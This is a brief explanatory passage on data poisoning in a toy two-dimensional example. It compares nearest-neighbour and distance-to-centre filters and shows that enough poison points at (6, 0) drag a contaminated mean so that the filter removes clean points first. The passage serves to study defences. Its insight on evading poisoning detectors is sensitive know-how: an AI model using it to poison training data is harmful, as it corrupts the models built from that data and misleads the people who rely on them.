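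Whether adding more poison points makes them easier to detect depends on the detector. The nearest-neighbour filter detects four poison points at (6, 0) but misses six, even though six is the stronger attack. With the distance-to-centre filter, the number doesn't matter as long as the defender knows the clean mean. If the defender calculates the mean from the poisoned data, adding more poison moves the mean towards the poison and away from the clean points. With eleven poison points at (6, 0) and ten clean negatives, the mean is at 2.19 on the first axis. The poison is then 3.81 units from the mean and a typical clean negative is 4.19 units away, so a filter that removes the furthest points first removes clean ones.
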